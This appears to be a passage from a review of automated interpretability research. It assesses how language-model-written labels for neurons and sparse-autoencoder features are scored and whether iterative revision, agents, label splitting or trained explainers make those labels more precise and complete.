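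Methods that used only the most strongly activating images tended to produce labels that were too specific and did not describe weaker activations. The low recall of GPT-4's labels is the same kind of error and likely has a similar cause. One of the five methods, Oikarinen and Weng's weighted lists of concepts, was designed to explain the whole range of activations, which the paper suggests is why it did well.

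For text, a program can sometimes replace the human judge. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which language models turned some feature labels into regular expressions (searchable text patterns). The researchers then compared where each pattern matched with where the feature was active. About half of the labels were almost perfect, with an F1 of at least 0.995. The rest were too broad to varying degrees, often because the label named a word but left out the necessary context.

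This method comes close to measuring precision and recall as defined, because it compares every match with every activation. But it works only for labels that a pattern can capture, and these are probably among the easiest to get right. If the model that writes the pattern makes an error, that would also count against the label.

All yes-or-no tests also ignore how strong an activation is. Zhang and Wang built 80 artificial features, each with a high, a middle and a zero level of activation. They wrote a correct description of each feature and another that swapped the high and middle levels. With yes-or-no scores and a version of fuzzing, the correct description scored higher for at most 22 of the 80 features. With a score based on predicted strength, it scored higher for 67. Someone who wants to know only when a feature is active can ignore this error, but it matters to anyone who uses the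 activation as a measure of degree.

### What researchers use now

Simulation was still the most common score in late 2025. Feldhus and Kopf's (2025) survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, lists 11 studies that used it and only one that used detection and fuzzing. Later studies, including that of van der Ben and colleagues, have adopted both. Feldhus and Kopf also criticize simulation for relying on a second model that is itself hard to understand. A high score may reflect a good label or just a simulator that guesses well.

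Feldhus and Kopf see a trend toward combining several kinds of test, as FADE does. But the studies still use different units, texts and cut-offs, so nobody can compare their figures to see whether labels have improved since 2023. The survey recommends a shared benchmark of model components with agreed "gold" descriptions. Building one for hidden neurons would be difficult, since researchers would first have to agree on what each neuron responds to.

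## Whether revising labels against counterexamples improves them

A counterexample is an input on which a label's prediction is wrong. To revise a label, a researcher or a language model looks for counterexamples, measures the neuron's activations on them and rewrites the label to fit. Text written to fit a label can reveal only false alarms, where the label predicts an activation that doesn't occur. Finding missed activations requires looking at text that activates the neuron, or testing text that resembles the label's concept but doesn't fit it.

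Most studies of revised labels report neither precision nor recall, and no one appears to have run the Stanford-led test on revised labels. Readers therefore have to infer from other scores which error, if any, a revision corrected.

### OpenAI's revisions

Bills and colleagues raised simulation scores by having GPT-4 propose counterexamples to its labels and then revise the labels to account for them, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a figure for the gain. Some versions of the idea may not have worked, since the project's credits for this work include "many crucial investigations" into a negative finding.

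The simulation score is a poor measure of whether revising labels against counterexamples improves them, because false alarms rarely occur in the scoring excerpts, so precision may have improved much more than the score did.

Recall may also have fallen. Suppose GPT-4 is revising the label "the word 'stop'" for the neuron that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and it tests the label on sentences with "the bus stop" and "don't stop" but not "won't stop". The obvious revision is "'stop' after 'don't'". On the 40 invented sentences used earlier, this raises precision from 0.40 to 1.00 and lowers recall from 1.00 to 0.50. F1 rises from 0.57 to 0.67, so the revision counts as an improvement, although the label is still wrong.

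### Better examples and more candidates

EleutherAI's researchers tried to prevent missed activations by changing which examples they gave the explainer. They found that labels written only from the strongest activations tend to be too narrow, and that those written from the whole activation range generalize better. For the feature that responds to "buff", sampling from the whole range raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

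That gain was probably in recall. If the scoring model correctly rejected all the random passages, which made up half of the test, the share of activating passages that it recognized rose from 0.48 to 0.86. Precision may not have improved, since the new label still covered cushions.

In Transluce's 2024 method, an explainer writes several descriptions of a neuron and a simulator scores each one on held-out text. The method keeps the highest-scoring description and doesn't use counterexamples. In the input test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, choosing descriptions this way raised the pass rate by about four percentage points, which suggests somewhat fewer false alarms, but there is no similar sign of better recall. Puri and colleagues' finding that top-scoring labels had lower purity doesn't settle the question, because they compared different neurons rather than candidate labels for the same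 neuron.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also found that labels tend to be too broad. To find harder counterexamples, they tested labels on "close negative sentences", chosen by similarity, instead of random ones. A sentence about a bus stop is a much better test of the label "the word 'stop'" than an unrelated sentence. Close negatives mainly improve the measurement of precision. They then refined the labels step by step through a tree of alternatives and wrote them in a structured format with separate components. They report that both the tree and the format improved the labels, and that the harder sentences exposed biases in existing methods.

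### An agent that tests its own labels

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) automated the whole cycle of testing and revising labels for sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2 models. A language model agent chooses and runs its own tests. For each candidate label, it writes 12 sentences that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It then measures the activations, looks at where the label did worst and proposes a revision.

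The matched controls improve on OpenAI's method because they can reveal both kinds of error. For example, if the label is "small or minor changes" and the neuron activates on a control that mentions a major change, this shows that the neuron also responds to major changes, which the label leaves out.

The agent ranks the labels on seven measures and averages the ranks. The measures include detection, a judge model's rating, and the gap in activation between the sentences and the controls. The same language model wrote the starting label in one attempt from strongly activating text. After up to four rounds of revision, one of the revised labels ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The table shows the percentage of features for which each round's label ranked first.

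| Model and layer | Features | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |

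These results are weaker than they look, because the original label is compared with four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and their ranks independent, the original would rank first 20% of the time and a revision 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are very close to that. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first almost twice as often as it would by chance.

But the revisions may not be independent. If all four are nearly identical, the test is closer to comparing one revision with the original, and the original would win about half the time by chance. A win rate of 80% for the revisions would then be a clear improvement. The figures are therefore compatible with anything from no gain to a large one. A fairer test would compare only the final revision with the original, or give the one-shot method five attempts too.

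### A label that became French

One feature in Gemma-2 2B is an example of successful revision. Its original label was "Expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". The agent found that the feature responds to informal French, and all four revisions mention this. The table gives two of the seven measures. Cohen's d is the difference in average activation between the sentences written to fit the label and the controls, divided by their standard deviation.

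| Label | Detection F1 | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Original: knowledge, technology and troubleshooting | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Round 1: colloquial French about technology | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| Round 2: informal French, particularly about technology | 1.00 | 2.53 |
| Round 3: informal French, focusing on technology | 1.00 | −0.72 |
| Round 4: informal French, focusing on technology | 1.00 | 1.39 |

The rise in d from 0.00 to 2.53 is good evidence of fewer false alarms. Sentences written from the original label activated the feature no more than the controls did, but sentences written from the second revision activated it far more.

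The detection score is much less informative because it comes from only ten examples, five activating and five inactive. An F1 of 0.89 here means one missed activation and no false alarms, so the improvement to 1.00 is a change in one answer. The test was also lenient, since the original label scored 0.89 without mentioning French.

The third revision is worded almost like the second but has a d of −0.72. The agent writes new sentences for every label, so part of the difference between two labels comes from the sentences. Testing every label on the same set of sentences would remove this problem.

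All four revisions also kept the reference to technology. If the feature responds to informal French on any subject, the revised labels are too narrow. French sentences about technology would not reveal this error, because they would all activate the feature. The agent would have to try French sentences about cooking or football.

Another of the seven measures, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando call "Fuzzing F1", rewards broad labels. The agent marks one or two random words in each activating example, and a model judges whether those words are responsible for the activation. The score is the share of "yes" answers, which is not an F1. No example has a known correct answer of "no", so the measure can't detect false alarms, and a label that fits every word would get a perfect score.

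### Counterexamples the agent doesn't think of

The agent stops when the top label is stable, its rank has stopped improving much and new controls reveal no more counterexamples. This can happen because the label is right, or because the agent can't come up with more tests that would show it is wrong. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that the labels depend on how well the language model can write informative tests, which is harder for abstract or context-dependent features.

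Some errors are easy to find this way. An agent testing a label about "below" would probably try "above". But for the neuron labeled "days of the week", it would more likely try months or holidays than "on Facebook". If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, controls that resemble the label are unlikely to reveal those the label leaves out.

The agent can report several meanings when different labels do about equally well. It did so for a feature that seemed to respond to scientific writing as well as to code and equations. A label for code and equations, which came from another part of the system, ranked first, and the original label, about medical research, ranked second. All four revisions ranked below the original, so revising did not help for this feature.

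Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tried the method on neurons in a small model trained on Python code, with most of its weights forced to zero. Such models tend to have cleaner neurons than GPT-2 XL. Using the labels of 14 neurons to predict whether a test prompt would activate each neuron gave an average accuracy of 75%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 100% for a neuron that detects error-handling code and 69% for one that detects class definitions. The study gives no accuracy for labels written in one attempt, so it doesn't show how much the revisions contributed.

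Cost is no longer a serious obstacle to revising labels. With GPT-4o mini, revising a label takes 13 calls to the model instead of one and costs about $0.006, or about $1,900 for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. With GPT-5.4, it would cost an estimated $0.124 per label, or about $38,000 in total.

### Splitting one label into several

If a neuron responds to several concepts, rewriting a single short label may never make it complete. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, give such neurons several labels. Their method has four steps:

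1. GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate the neuron and describes every pattern it can find.
2. GPT-4o splits these descriptions into separate conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in a comment".
3. A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps the most typical one from each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each of these up to five times, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the candidate with the highest simulation score.

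The researchers applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. For comparison, they used the same labels without the final step. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Model | Labels per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

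Only a simulation-type score rose here. The researchers say the first step aims for recall and the last for precision, but they measured neither. They also didn't compare the scores of split labels with those of a single label, so the table shows the effect of rewriting labels but not of splitting them.

Part of the gain may be luck, because the final score seems to come from the same excerpts that were used to choose which candidate to keep. Suppose 40 candidates are equally good, but their scores on a particular set of excerpts vary with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest-scoring one will then be about 0.065 above the average, which is as large as some of the gains in the table. Scoring the chosen candidate on new excerpts would show how much of the improvement is real.

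The published example, a neuron in layer 5 of the Llama model, raises other doubts. GPT-4o's first descriptions concerned words such as "Calculate", the beginnings of comments in computer code, and faulty or unfinished code. Splitting them produced at least 16 conditions, which clustering and rewriting reduced to six final labels. None of the six mentions calculation, although it was the main subject of the first description. If the neuron does respond to "Calculate", the method dropped a correct part of its explanation.

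Three of the six labels overlap because they all concern the "#" symbol or the start of a comment, so the number of labels is not a reliable count of the neuron's separate meanings. After five rounds of rewriting, one label still refers to unusual or empty double curly brackets. In other examples from the paper, double curly brackets mark the words that activated the neuron, so this label may partly describe the researchers' markup.

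Adding labels can also lower precision. If a neuron is predicted to be active whenever any of its labels fits, each new label can only raise recall or leave it unchanged, but it may add false alarms. Liu and colleagues compare their labels with one written by Transluce's method for a neuron that responds to US college towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. Their labels are the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town or city in the world. The last label covers the other two, so their description has far worse precision than Transluce's unless the neuron also responds to cities such as Paris and Tokyo. The paper compares only the wording of the descriptions and gives no scores for them.

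### Training an explainer on activations

*SAEExplainer* trains an explainer on many features at once instead of revising one label at a time. The explainer is a language model that receives a sparse-autoencoder feature's direction as an input to one of its early layers. It is never given text that activates the feature.

The explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand new features, and another model writes four short texts from each candidate. The candidate whose texts produce the highest activation becomes the preferred answer, and a clearly lower-scoring one becomes the rejected answer. The explainer trains on these pairs in two rounds, with new candidates for the second.

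In the main test, a model writes ten new sentences from each label, using a different prompt. A sentence counts as a success if its highest activation is more than half the highest that Neuronpedia has recorded for the feature. The table gives the percentage of successes for 300 features per layer that were not used in training.

| Model and layer | Neuronpedia default | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *SAEExplainer* |
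|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 20 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 31 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-2 27B, 10 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma-2 27B, 22 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

This is the clearest evidence that feedback from activations can reduce false alarms. The success rate, which is close to precision with a high cut-off, rose in every layer. On the two smaller models, though, Claude's labels, written without feedback, achieved at least three-quarters of the same gain over the default labels, which came from GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model. Even the trained explainer's labels fail on 42% to 73% of the sentences, although some of those sentences probably activate the feature weakly and would count as hits with a cut-off of zero.

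None of this measures recall, which the training may well lower. For example, one feature in the Llama model had the label "references to naval ships and their specifications" after the imitation stage, and none of the sentences written from it succeeded. After the first round of feedback, the label covered shipbuilding and naval history, particularly classes of ships and what became of them, and 80% of the sentences succeeded. The final label is about shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, and all of the sentences succeeded.

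The first revision was clearly an improvement. The second is harder to judge, because an increase from eight successes in ten to ten in ten could easily be chance. If most sentences about shipbuilding already activated the feature, it may respond to American and French ships too. Adding the Royal Navy to the label would then make its predictions slightly more reliable but exclude real activations, and the generation test can't detect that loss.

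The training signal encourages this kind of narrowing, since a label scores well by naming whatever activates the feature most strongly. The signal is also only a rough guide to precision, because it counts only the best of a label's four texts. If each text has a 30% chance of succeeding, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the four will.

*SAEExplainer* reports a similar trade-off. When the explainer chose from ten candidates instead of two, its success rate rose, but its labels became worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output. The paper attributes this to selecting for high activation, which it says "inherently narrows the semantic scope".

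The tests of inactive text are too easy to reveal much. The prompt is for sentences that are "completely unrelated" to the label, so even a very broad label would pass. A small test with people was harder. Three annotators read each label and had to tell a text that activated the feature from a similar one that did not activate it at all. On average, they were right for 43.7 of 50 features with the trained explainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default labels; guessing would give 25. The gap between the trained explainer and the default labels is too large to be luck, but the three-feature gap between the trained explainer and Claude could be luck.

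### How to judge an interpretability agent

Another way to test an agent is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as human researchers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six published studies of circuits, which are groups of model parts that carry out a task together. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, had to describe what each part, usually an attention head, does. It made an average of 14 tool calls per part, forming and testing hypotheses over four or five rounds. The comparison system gave the same model a fixed set of results and had it write its description in one attempt.

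The agent matched the published descriptions about as often as the one-shot system did. It designed sensible tests, such as replacing the people in a sentence with companies to see whether a head behaved the same way, but these didn't bring its answers closer to the experts'. More rounds of testing may therefore not produce better labels, though descriptions of attention heads may differ from neuron labels.

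The experts' answers were also sometimes wrong. One study had described a head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 new examples and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that tested this head carefully would lose points for disagreeing with the original description.

Claude had also memorized at least one of the circuits. When asked about it without any experimental results, it listed the individual heads and their published roles. To see whether it was relying on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the mixture was noise, then fell sharply. So the model depended at least partly on the evidence. Its success with moderately noisy results could be due to memory or to patterns that survived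 the noise.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no expert answers. It tests whether the heads an agent groups together are interchangeable, since swapping the weights of two heads that do the same job should barely change the model's output. The measure runs from −1 to 1. On five tasks, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the one-shot system's between −0.09 and 0.02. Both systems did better than random, but neither was consistently better than the other.

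Memorization could also affect revised labels for GPT-2 XL, because OpenAI's labels have been public since 2023 and newer models may have learned some of them. The kind of test Huang and colleagues used is less vulnerable because it compares a label with the neuron's activations, not with a published answer. Testing a revised label would also require new sentences, because an agent that revised its label to fit 24 sentences should do well on those 24 even if the label is wrong about others.
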